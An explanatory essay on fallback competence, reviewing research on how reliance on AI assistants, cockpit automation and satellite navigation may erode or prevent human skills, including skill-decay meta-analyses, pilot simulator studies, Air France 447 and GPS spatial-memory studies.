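# Keeping the skills people need when AI assistants fail

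## What is fallback competence, and how could a study show it eroding?

Fallback competence is the ability to do a task to an acceptable standard when the tool that usually helps is missing or wrong. People now use digital aids for much of the work of navigating, remembering, calculating, writing and diagnosing, and AI assistants do a growing share of it. These aids work most of the time, so people seldom have to manage without them, and few know how well they would do.

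Fallback competence is how well a person can do a task when the tool they rely on fails. If a driver's phone dies halfway across a city she has never visited, her fallback competence is how well she can find her hotel without it. She may manage by reading road signs, buying a map or asking at a petrol station, or she may have no idea which way she is facing. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job, since arriving twenty minutes late is fine for a tourist and terrible for an ambulance crew.

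The phone had allowed her to practise cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, defined this as using physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Offloading need not do harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers neglect harms to the mind, but they grant that adults who already know arithmetic gain speed and lose little or nothing by using a calculator.

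The phrase "who already know arithmetic" matters because it separates deskilling from never-skilling. Deskilling means losing a skill one already had, and Chalkidis and Søgaard describe it as a slow, partial loss rather than a point at which the skill is gone. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work through which people learn it. If the driver used paper maps for twenty years before she bought a smartphone, she may be deskilled. Her nineteen-year-old son, who has never driven without an app, is never-skilled because he didn't learn to navigate in the first place. Medical writers worry about both but use varying terms. The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for missed chances to acquire a skill.

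Never-skilling can also happen to experienced people. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) points out that a senior doctor is a novice with an unfamiliar disease, and may never learn to recognise it if software supplies the diagnosis first. Greengrass distinguishes this from mis-skilling, in which people absorb a tool's mistakes into their own reasoning.

### Three ways the help can fail

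An aid can be unavailable or wrong, or the situation can be outside its range, and each failure requires a different human skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, discusses an editorial on training in which the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology made similar distinctions.

The dead phone and an AI outage are both cases of an unavailable aid. An AI outage is a period when people cannot use an AI service because of a fault with the provider, the cloud, the network or the power supply. The driver knows at once that she has no help, and she needs to be able to do the whole task herself, including the parts she used to begin only when prompted. Greengrass suggests that a clinician accustomed to step-by-step AI prompts may keep reasoning one step at a time after the prompts stop, when planning ahead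 would work better.

When a navigation app is wrong, it keeps running as usual. It may direct a user over a bridge that closed last month, or to a street of the same name in another suburb, with no signal that she should take over. She needs her own rough idea of the right answer, the habit of comparing it with the screen, and the confidence to overrule the app when the two disagree. Part of this is metacognition, people's judgement and control of their own thinking, including how well they know what they can do alone.

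The imaging review describes a randomised mammography experiment in which readers received software suggestions that were deliberately wrong for some cases. Accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience therefore protected readers only partly. Because the experiment compared good advice with bad advice, it measured how far readers followed the software on the day and did not test whether they had lost any skill.

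A tool can also work as intended and still be no use in a particular case. A navigation app designed for cars may send the driver of a tall van to a low bridge. Regulators clear ultrasound software for particular views and groups of patients, and its measurements may be less accurate for children or for people with obesity or unusual anatomy. In such cases, a person has to know roughly where the tool's limits lie, notice that the case is beyond them, and then improvise. Medical educators call the ability to improvise adaptive expertise, and *Deskilling dilemma* raises concerns about clinicians who excel only in tightly defined, well-supported situations.

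A person can have one of these abilities without the other. Someone may be able to do a sum by hand and still accept a wrong answer from a calculator. Most trials of whether AI weakens skill have taken the tool away, so their results apply more directly to outages than to errors. To learn whether people catch errors, researchers have to plant some. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a proposal for evaluating AI fact-checking tools, that researchers cannot tell whether people rely on an assistant sensibly if it is always correct.

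### Why a good score with the tool tells so little

Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) describes performance as something that fluctuates and that an observer can measure during or right after practice. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something much later and use it in new circumstances.

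Learning can happen with no visible performance. In Soderstrom and Bjork's example, a newcomer to a city rides the bus to work every day and gradually learns the route, but nobody can tell until she has to drive it.

The opposite also happens, and it matters more for anyone judging an AI assistant. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, people learned three patterns of arm movement, each of which involved knocking over small barriers in a set order. One group practised each pattern 18 times in a row, and the other did the same number of trials with the patterns mixed unpredictably. The first group was faster throughout practice, but the mixed-practice group did better overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. Rohrer and Taylor found a similar reversal in 2007 with students solving problems on the volume of solids. Students who practised one shape at a time solved more problems during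 practice, but those who practised the shapes in mixed order did better a week later. In both studies, judging the methods only by performance during practice would have favoured the one that led to worse results later.

An assistant can make practice far easier than a convenient ordering of exercises does. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that recalling, monitoring oneself and correcting errors feel like friction but are part of how skill forms, so an assistant that does them by default would also take away chances to learn. There is some direct evidence that assisted scores make people look more skilled than they are. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants took a test alone, did puzzles with AI help available, then worked alone again. Their scores in the middle phase systematically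 overstated how well they later did unaided.

For this reason the basic instrument in the field is the unassisted test, a measure of what people can do with the tool taken away, compared with their own earlier score or with people who never had the tool. Fan puts the idea in symbols. Let *Y* be the output someone produces with the tool, and let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be what that person can do alone before and after a period of use. The change in skill is then

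Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

and a rise in *Y* does not settle even the sign of Δ*K*. Usage records cannot help here, however many there are. Fan notes that one of the largest collections, the Anthropic Economic Index, draws on more than four million conversations with the company's AI assistant, and it holds tasks, patterns of use and outputs but neither *K*₀ nor *K*₁.

### What each comparison can prove

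The simplest study compares users with non-users at a single moment. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Such a result can show that AI use and lower scores go together, but not which came first. People who find a task hard have more reason to get help with it, and age or schooling may affect both. If people who get lost easily were more likely to use a navigation app, the app would look harmful in this kind of study even if it had no effect on their skills.

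Testing the same people before and after they start using AI avoids the problem of differences between groups. It is also the only direct way to show deskilling, because showing that someone has lost skill requires an earlier measurement. But other things can change between the two tests. When endoscopists' unaided detection rates fell after AI arrived in their clinics, any other change over the same period could have contributed. A harder second test can also make it look as if people have lost skill. And people improve at tests by taking them. In the logic-puzzle study, participants who never asked for AI help did substantially better on the second unaided test than on the first, so heavy users with flat scores would have fallen behind them even though their own scores had not declined.

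Random assignment deals with most of this. Researchers randomly choose who gets the tool, then test everyone without it, as in the recent trials that take an AI assistant away. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a gap at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the tool or from something that came with it.

What a test can show depends on when people take it. A lower score a few minutes after they lose access to the AI assistant may reflect lost skill, but Riva and colleagues point out that it may also reflect lower motivation or the disruption of a changed way of working. An immediate test is therefore decent evidence about the first hour of an outage but weak evidence about lasting ability. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days and using new items, so that nobody can score by remembering old answers. Even a test after that delay cannot establish an effect that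 lasts for months.

What a study can show also depends on what the researchers randomised. Fan gives the highest rank to experiments that assigned the form of help, such as answers to one group and hints to another, but counted only three. More trials have assigned access to an assistant and then observed how people used it. If people in such a trial who asked for explanations did better than those who asked for finished answers, that comparison has the same weakness as one between users and non-users, because abler or keener learners may be the ones who ask for explanations.

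Losing participants can also undermine random assignment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian, Dumbalska and colleagues (2026) removed 82 participants from their second experiment for failing an attention check. They removed similar shares of the AI group (11.7%) and the control group (12.9%), and took this as a sign that the groups were still alike in skill. Trattner argues that similar rates do not guarantee that the same kinds of people left each group.

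What a gap in scores between AI users and a control group means depends on what the control group was doing. Trattner gives an invented example in which some people practise judging claims with an AI tool, some practise without it, and some do something unrelated. When they are later tested without the tool, the three groups average 70%, 70% and 60% correct. The AI users score the same as the people who practised without the tool, but ten percentage points higher than those who did not practise.

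Suppose everyone scores 60% at the outset, and by the end the AI users score 65% and the people who practised alone score 70%. The AI users have missed some learning but still improved, so a headline about AI eroding skills would be false. To show loss, the study would have to find the AI users below their own starting point, say at 55%. Even then, AI might not be especially to blame, since skills fade when people stop using them for any reason (skill decay). Only a comparison with a group that neither practised nor used the tool could show whether using AI was worse for skills than doing nothing.

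Trattner distinguishes fallback competence and its erosion from "tool-removal cost", the difference between people's current scores with and without the tool. The name can wrongly suggest that the tool has weakened people's skills. A crane operator has a very large tool-removal cost, but that doesn't show that the crane has weakened his arms.

To judge whether people are competent enough, someone has to set an acceptable standard separately from these gaps, because an unaided score of 65% may be ample for one task and dangerous for another.

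Researchers often have no earlier score for comparison. A clinician who fails an unaided test today may have lost the skill or may never have had it, and Greengrass notes that the two can look identical. Memory research offers a way to distinguish them, because people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material. Greengrass predicts that a clinician who lost the skill will recover it quickly after seeing cases like those on the test again, while one who never had it will learn more slowly. That prediction still needs testing with clinicians.

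### Reading the numbers

Researchers in this area often measure the size of a gap with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had just lost their AI assistant solved 0.71 of the test problems on average, and the control group solved 0.77. The standard deviation in the AI group was 0.36. If the control group's scores spread about as widely, *d* is 0.06 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

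An odds ratio compares two groups on an outcome that either happens or doesn't. It is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 75 of 100 people who learned a city by themselves find the hotel, their odds are 75 to 25, or 3. If 60 of 100 app users find it, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 2, although the first group succeeded only 1.25 times as often. Fan cites a trial with 329 students in which those who got direct instructions from an AI had 2.93 times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who got only prompts to reflect. Their chance of revising was therefore less than 2.93 times as high.

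Researchers call a gap statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. A gap that misses this bar may still be real, because a small study can overlook a modest effect. Trattner therefore wants researchers to name in advance the smallest difference that would matter, and to claim equal skill only if the whole confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, falls within that margin. Few studies of AI and learning are large enough for this. Fan cites a review of 56 such studies in which only 21% met the minimum requirements for statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, so many reports of "no difference" are better read as inconclusive.

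## How fast do unused skills fade, and what did cockpit automation do to pilots?

Skill decay is easy to test by having people learn something, stop doing it, and try again later. The earliest researchers tested themselves. Swift (1906) learned to type over 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type in five months of daily practice, then tested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Tatel (2023) reviews these cases in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* and finds that in each, the person came back worse than he had been but regained his old level in less time than it had first taken him.

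Regaining a skill quickly is good enough for riding a bicycle, because a few wobbles do no harm. In resuscitation, as Tatel points out, the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives, so the quality of the first attempt matters more than how quickly the skill returns.

### How much people lose

The best-known estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles in which people did a task, went without it for a while and did it again. According to Tatel, the meta-analysis found that performance dropped by almost nothing in the first day and by roughly 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year.

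The losses in between do not rise smoothly. They average 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.39 after three to six months. People do not forget more in a week than in three months, so the uneven pattern probably reflects different tasks at different intervals. Some of the studies had people memorise nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly. Half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year. In 2013, Wang and colleagues pooled studies of the kind of training that organisations give. They found a smaller loss of 0.71 standard deviations after three to six months and had no results beyond 180 days.

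Tatel gathered far more studies but kept to skills that involve movement, from sports to medical procedures. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports. The average loss grows by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers score accuracy, and by 0.06 when they score speed or a mixture of the two. For accuracy, the fitted line is

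loss after *t* months = 0.25 + 0.08*t*

which comes to about 1.2 standard deviations after a year. Training had raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so about a fifth of the gain remains. The dissertation gives these estimates of the share of the training gain that people still have:

| Months without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
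| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | 0% | 12% | 16% |

The two-year estimates are much less reliable than the three-month ones. Only 14 of the 493 intervals in the dissertation's main analysis were longer than a year, so the later estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the line stays straight. Individual studies also differed widely from the average. Length of disuse explains only about 14% of the variation in the accuracy results, so it is a fairly weak guide to how much a particular person has lost.

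In 378 of the 1,352 results Tatel coded, people did better at the later test than at the end of training, usually because the test came within a week and acted as further practice. Tatel suspects that the averages understate the loss, since many studies report one score for a whole test session, during which people are already relearning. Some results are much worse than the averages. In one study the dissertation cites, only 5% of medical students passed a first aid and basic life support test two years after qualifying in those skills.

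### Which skills go first

Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In the 1998 analysis, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on mainly cognitive tasks and 0.75 on mainly physical ones. Wang and colleagues found a loss of 0.35 on tasks that required much thinking and little movement, and a small gain on tasks of the opposite kind. Wang's earlier dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater decay to heavier cognitive demands and to tasks that follow a fixed sequence of steps to a definite end.

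The evidence on time pressure is much less clear. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.33 on speed measures and 1.02 on accuracy measures, so people seemed to keep their speed better than their accuracy. But people can trade one for the other. Someone who feels rusty may slow down to avoid mistakes, and so look no less accurate even though the underlying skill has declined. Wang and colleagues found slightly more decay on tasks that demand quick, well-ordered actions. Tatel found the reverse, at least where the score mixed speed and accuracy. None of these analyses compared the same rusty people with and without a deadline, which would matter most in an emergency.

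How well people first learned a skill also affects how fast it fades. Overlearning is practice that continues after a person can already do the task properly. In a 1992 meta-analysis, Driskell and colleagues found that it moderately improved later retention (*d* = 0.63). A common explanation draws on the three phases of skill that Fitts and Posner described in 1967. People first work out the rules with effort, then apply them with fewer mistakes, and eventually perform the task with little attention. Overlearning carries them into the last phase, where they no longer have to recall each step before taking it. Repetition also strengthens the remembered link between a situation, the movement made in response and the result.

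Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this benefit from overlearning, but 87% of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to show how far people had overlearned. Tatel adds that few people reach the automatic phase in training. Soldiers who repeatedly assemble and disassemble their weapons are one exception.

Overlearning also seems to preserve physical skills better than mental ones. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments until they were proficient, then had them stop flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps remained and picturing where the aircraft was. American rules reflect that difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but has to stop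 flying by instruments after six months of inactivity.

### Bainbridge's argument

Those pilots stopped flying altogether, whereas pilots and plant operators who work with automation may be busy all day without practising the skill they would need if it failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic account of why this is a problem, mostly using examples from industrial process control.

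She began with the system's designer, who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

To take over from automation, an operator needs skill with the controls, which deteriorates when he doesn't use it. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. An operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

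The operator also needs knowledge of the process. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Many supervisors of automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand and still relied on what they had learned then. They risked losing their skills (deskilling), while later generations, who could not be expected to have the same knowledge, risked never developing those skills (never-skilling).

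Part of the argument applies even to operators who have kept their skills. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that feel, and at first can act only on minimal information.

The operator also cannot prepare by watching closely all day. Laboratory work on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. The company installed the computer because it makes the decisions better than he does, so he is poorly placed to check them. Bainbridge ended with the irony that the most successful automation, which seldom needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

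She argued from engineering experience and a few studies, and did not estimate how much skill operators lose or how soon. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment based on case studies, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Measuring the size of the effect requires testing people who have worked with automation for years, and researchers have tested airline pilots most directly.

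### Pilots with the automation switched off

On a modern airliner, an autopilot can work the controls while an autothrottle manages the engines. When a pilot flies by hand, a flight director shows which control movements to make. The flight management computer follows the programmed route, and an alerting system reports failures.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found that they performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. This is evidence that the pilots had weak manual flying skills, but not that those skills had declined, because the pilots had no earlier scores for comparison.

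Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, separated the physical part of flying from the mental part. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from American airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All 16 said they had received considerable early training in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon. Only two now sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised beacon navigation without the computer's route as a reference.

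The pilots spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) with different amounts of automation. Another 747 pilot sat beside them as part of the experiment and did the tasks they delegated but, unlike a real colleague, did not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

The pilots' hand control held up fairly well. During arrivals they strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds on full automation, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director on, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. The differences were not statistically significant. The missed approach, a busy phase of flight, was harder. Pilots strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other, an odds ratio of 9. Casner and colleagues call the skills "mostly intact" and liken the lapses to the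 rustiness that Ebbatson and colleagues described in 2010 after comparing airline pilots' handling with their recent flying experience. With only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 navigated without a significant error. They still knew how to use the radio equipment, and 15 of them tuned the beacon correctly, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four never set the final approach course printed on the chart and flew at least two nautical miles east of the point where they should have abandoned the landing. Three more announced that point at least three miles too early or too late. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Four read aloud an instruction on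 the chart to descend and then did not descend.

Casner and colleagues also tested how pilots respond when an aid is wrong, by secretly disabling the alerting system and introducing three instrument faults. When a pilot's altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 10 checked the other heading indicators and 9 diagnosed the fault.

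For the third fault, the researchers blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.) Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice before they resolved the problem, while the rest set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others on any of the three faults.

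About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots' minds were off the flight 20% of the time on full automation, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their mental skills depends on whether they follow what the computer is doing. That may be right, but easily distracted pilots might navigate worse no matter how automated the cockpits they had flown in.

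Practice may also explain why the pilots' handling skills held up better than their mental skills. Eleven of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which gave them some practice at handling but none at beacon navigation. Mengelkoch's experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since those pilots stopped all practice for four months and still lost more of their mental skills. Neither study compared its pilots with colleagues who had spent the same years in less automated aircraft, so it remains uncertain how much of the difficulty comes from automation.

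Manual flying skill depends on recent practice when researchers measure it finely enough. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school or total flying hours did. *Stirring the Pot*, a later analysis of how pilots move the sidestick, found the same link with recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets.

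The comparison in *Flying the Needles* can't establish that automation "erodes" these skills, despite the paper's subtitle. Long-haul crews use a lot of automation, but they also make only a few flights a month, so they would have fewer approaches to practise on even without an autopilot. The study does give good reason to think that long experience doesn't replace recent practice. A captain with 15,000 hours who hasn't flown an approach by hand for months may be worse at it than a less experienced colleague who flew one last week.

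Recent airline reports also suggest that pilots' manual skills have declined, but they have a similar weakness. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes data from one large airline in which 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after they disconnected the autopilot on approach. Without a figure from the same airline 20 years ago, we can't tell whether that is a decline. The article also reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on real flights because they fear triggering the airline's flight-data alerts. If so, the airlines' monitoring causes some of the lost practice, and better manual-flying policies could restore it without changing the aircraft.

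### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls.

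The investigators then cite "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path," as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot who was flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall and did not make the control movements that might have recovered the aircraft.

People often cite the accident as proof that automation has made pilots forget how to fly. It does fit Bainbridge's account closely. The automation did the work while things were normal and handed it back at the moment when it was hardest, to people who had no time to build up a picture of what was happening. The simulator results also suggest that these copilots were not unusually bad pilots, since almost all of the experienced 747 pilots who met false airspeed readings flew on until the stall warning sounded.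 (In the simulator the readings agreed with one another and were all wrong, so the two situations were not identical.)

The accident is much weaker evidence that the copilots had lost a skill, because there is no earlier measure of their hand-flying at cruising altitude. The BEA also listed among the contributing factors that the crew had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had little chance to learn on the job either, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. More hand-flown approaches would help long-haul crews with their landings, but would not obviously have taught these two pilots what they needed to know.

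## Does satellite navigation weaken people's ability to find their way?

The airline pilots in Casner's simulator had kept more of their handling skill than of their navigation skill. Drivers and pedestrians now rely on a phone or dashboard device to navigate. It finds their position from satellites, usually those of the Global Positioning System (GPS), then chooses a route and announces each turn. Researchers tend to use "GPS" to mean all of these functions together.

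People who follow satellite navigation around a city may learn less about that city, and people who use it everywhere may become worse at finding their way in unfamiliar places. Experiments provide fairly good evidence that people learn less about a particular place. The evidence for a decline in general ability comes mostly from comparing heavier and lighter users, and poor navigators may simply have chosen to use GPS more.

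### Mental maps and learned turns

People who find their own way in a new place use some mixture of two strategies. One is to build a mental map, which psychologists call a cognitive map. Someone who knows that the station is north of the river and the market is east of the station can work out a short cut they have never taken. This strategy depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that also supports memory for events. According to *SPACE*, a 2026 paper on a digital test for older adults, place cells in the hippocampus code locations, while grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex track changes in position and direction.

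The other strategy is to learn a series of turns, such as left at the church and right at the petrol station. It depends on the caudate nucleus, a region that also supports habits like riding a bicycle. It takes little attention on a familiar route, but someone who knows only the turns is stuck if the road past the church is closed. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, cite studies in which damage to the hippocampal circuit impaired map learning but spared learned turns, and damage to the caudate circuit did the opposite.

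Following turn-by-turn guidance resembles navigating by learned turns, and Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that it may overuse the brain system for that strategy at the expense of the hippocampus. But a driver who learns a route by its turns has to link each turn to a place and remember the link next time, which she doesn't have to do when a voice announces the turn just before the junction. With guidance, she also doesn't need to know where she is in relation to anything else, so she gets little practice at either strategy. She still steers, but Bakdash, Linkenauger and Proffitt argued in 2008 that people need to make the decisions as well as control their own movement to learn a layout. *Online mobile map*, a later study of navigation tools, cites their argument.

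Brain imaging fits this account. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) taught 24 volunteers the streets of Soho in central London. They studied a training pack for a week, then took a two-hour walking tour with tests along the way. The next day they lay in a scanner and watched ten films of walks through the area. In five films they saw a destination and, before each junction, pressed a button to choose the shortest way there. They were right about 80% of the time. In the other five, they pressed the button shown on the screen.

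When the volunteers entered a new street while navigating, activity in the rear part of the right hippocampus rose or fell with the change in the number of streets they could go on to. When the film took a wrong turn and they had to replan, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex rose with the number of options beyond the next junction. Neither pattern appeared when they followed instructions.

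Nobody in the scanner used a GPS device, and the researchers had told people not to navigate during the guided films. The experiment shows that people don't do certain mental work while following instructions, but it cannot show that years of following them weaken the hippocampus.

### What people learn about a place while a device guides them

In 2008, Ishikawa and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. One group walked six routes with a GPS device, another used paper maps, and a third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had shown them the way. At the end of each route, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the path they had taken. The GPS group did worse on both tasks than the group that had been shown the way. They also walked farther and stopped more often than either other group. These differences may be partly due to the devices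 of the time, which had small screens and were unfamiliar to many people.

In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed route instructions made fewer wrong turns than people who used a map or a compass display, but they learned the layout less well. This is the gap between performance and learning that Soderstrom and Bjork described.

In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 18 of the 23 studies they found. They report correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that people who used GPS more tended to have lower scores. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that GPS use and the scores have in common.

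| What researchers measured | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of an environment (pointing, map drawing and similar tasks) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Finding the way, mostly with the device still on | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |

A correlation of −0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the variation, so the link with knowledge is real but small. The figure also combines experiments, in which people learned one place with a device, with surveys that compared habitual users. Six experiments tested knowledge of a place, and GPS users did worse in two, no differently in two, and better in two. But in one of the two favourable experiments, people could still use the device while they estimated directions, and in the other, GPS users did better only in the number of paths they drew.

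The wayfinding figure is weak evidence of how well people navigate without an aid, because most of those experiments tested people while they were using one. Six of those eight experiments found that the aid helped. Few studies in this literature test unassisted route-finding after a period of GPS use. Miola and colleagues also judged that about 69% of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, often because researchers gave no evidence that their navigation tasks were reliable.

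Hejtmánek and colleagues came closer to an unassisted test in 2018. They tracked people's eyes as they explored a virtual town with a GPS-like map on the screen, then tested them without the map. Those who had looked at the map for longer took less direct paths and knew less about the town. The map may have drawn their attention away from the streets. But participants chose how long to look at it, and those who found the town confusing had more reason to do so.

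### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot asked whether habitual GPS users navigate worse without a device in a place where they have never used one. They recruited 60 people aged 19 to 35 who said they drove at least four days a week in Montreal, and analysed results from 50. Interviewers asked how each person's GPS use had changed over the years and used the answers to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use. Two questionnaires covered how often people relied on GPS in various situations and how dependent on it they felt.

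The drivers then explored two virtual mazes. In one, twelve paths led out from a central platform in a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. The drivers saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned that the correct path lay just right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would go wrong.

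In the other maze, people collected objects from four of eight paths, then had to visit the remaining four without going back to the ones they had already used. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and described how they had solved it.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use relied less on mental maps. The correlation was −0.22 on the first trial with the new pairs in the twelve-path maze, and −0.20 for the strategy people reported using in the other maze. They also drew poorer maps (−0.22), used fewer landmarks (−0.21) and noticed fewer (−0.26). They learned both mazes as quickly as people with fewer hours. Total driving experience did not explain the results.

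Each of these correlations accounts for only about 4% to 7% of the variation. All five fall short of the correlation of about 0.28 that a conventional two-sided test requires for significance with 50 people. They met Dahmani and Bohbot's criterion partly because it was one-sided, which the researchers justified by having predicted the direction. The study compared eleven navigation scores with three measures of GPS use, and nine of the 33 correlations met the criterion. Chance alone would produce about two, so there is probably a real relationship, though the scores overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.

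Three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all the drivers back for a follow-up they had not originally planned. Only 13 returned, as many had been students and had left the city. The researchers compared each person's change in score with their hours of GPS use since the first visit, allowing for their starting score and earlier GPS use. Those who had used GPS more declined more steeply on the second trial with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.68), in map drawing (−0.52) and in the number of landmarks they used (−0.32).

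The study's only direct evidence that people lost ability (deskilling) comes from 13 people, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The confidence interval for the largest correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true link could be anything from very strong to slight. In a group this small, one or two unusual people can create or hide a correlation. All 13 used GPS during the three years, so there was no comparison with people who had stopped.

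The two parts of the study also agree less well than they seem to, with consistent results only for map drawing and the use of landmarks. On the first trial with the new pairs, greater lifetime GPS use went with lower scores in the original sample, but GPS use since then had no link with change in scores at follow-up (0.05). On the second trial, there was almost no link in the original sample (−0.08), but the link at follow-up was the strongest.

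Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions and ask for a larger replication. They suggest that heavy GPS users may rely less on the hippocampus, but they did not scan anyone's brain. They base the suggestion on earlier studies that linked performance in these mazes to hippocampal activity and size.

### Does GPS make poor navigators, or do poor navigators use GPS?

People who get lost, or only worry that they will, have reason to use GPS, so researchers have tried several ways to find out whether GPS use or poor navigation came first.

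Dahmani and Bohbot relied on a questionnaire, the Santa Barbara Sense of Direction Scale, to judge whether GPS use or poor navigation came first. People rate their own sense of direction on it. If people used GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction, they argue, heavy users should rate themselves lower. Lifetime hours of GPS use had almost no correlation with these ratings (0.07), so they concluded that GPS use probably came first.

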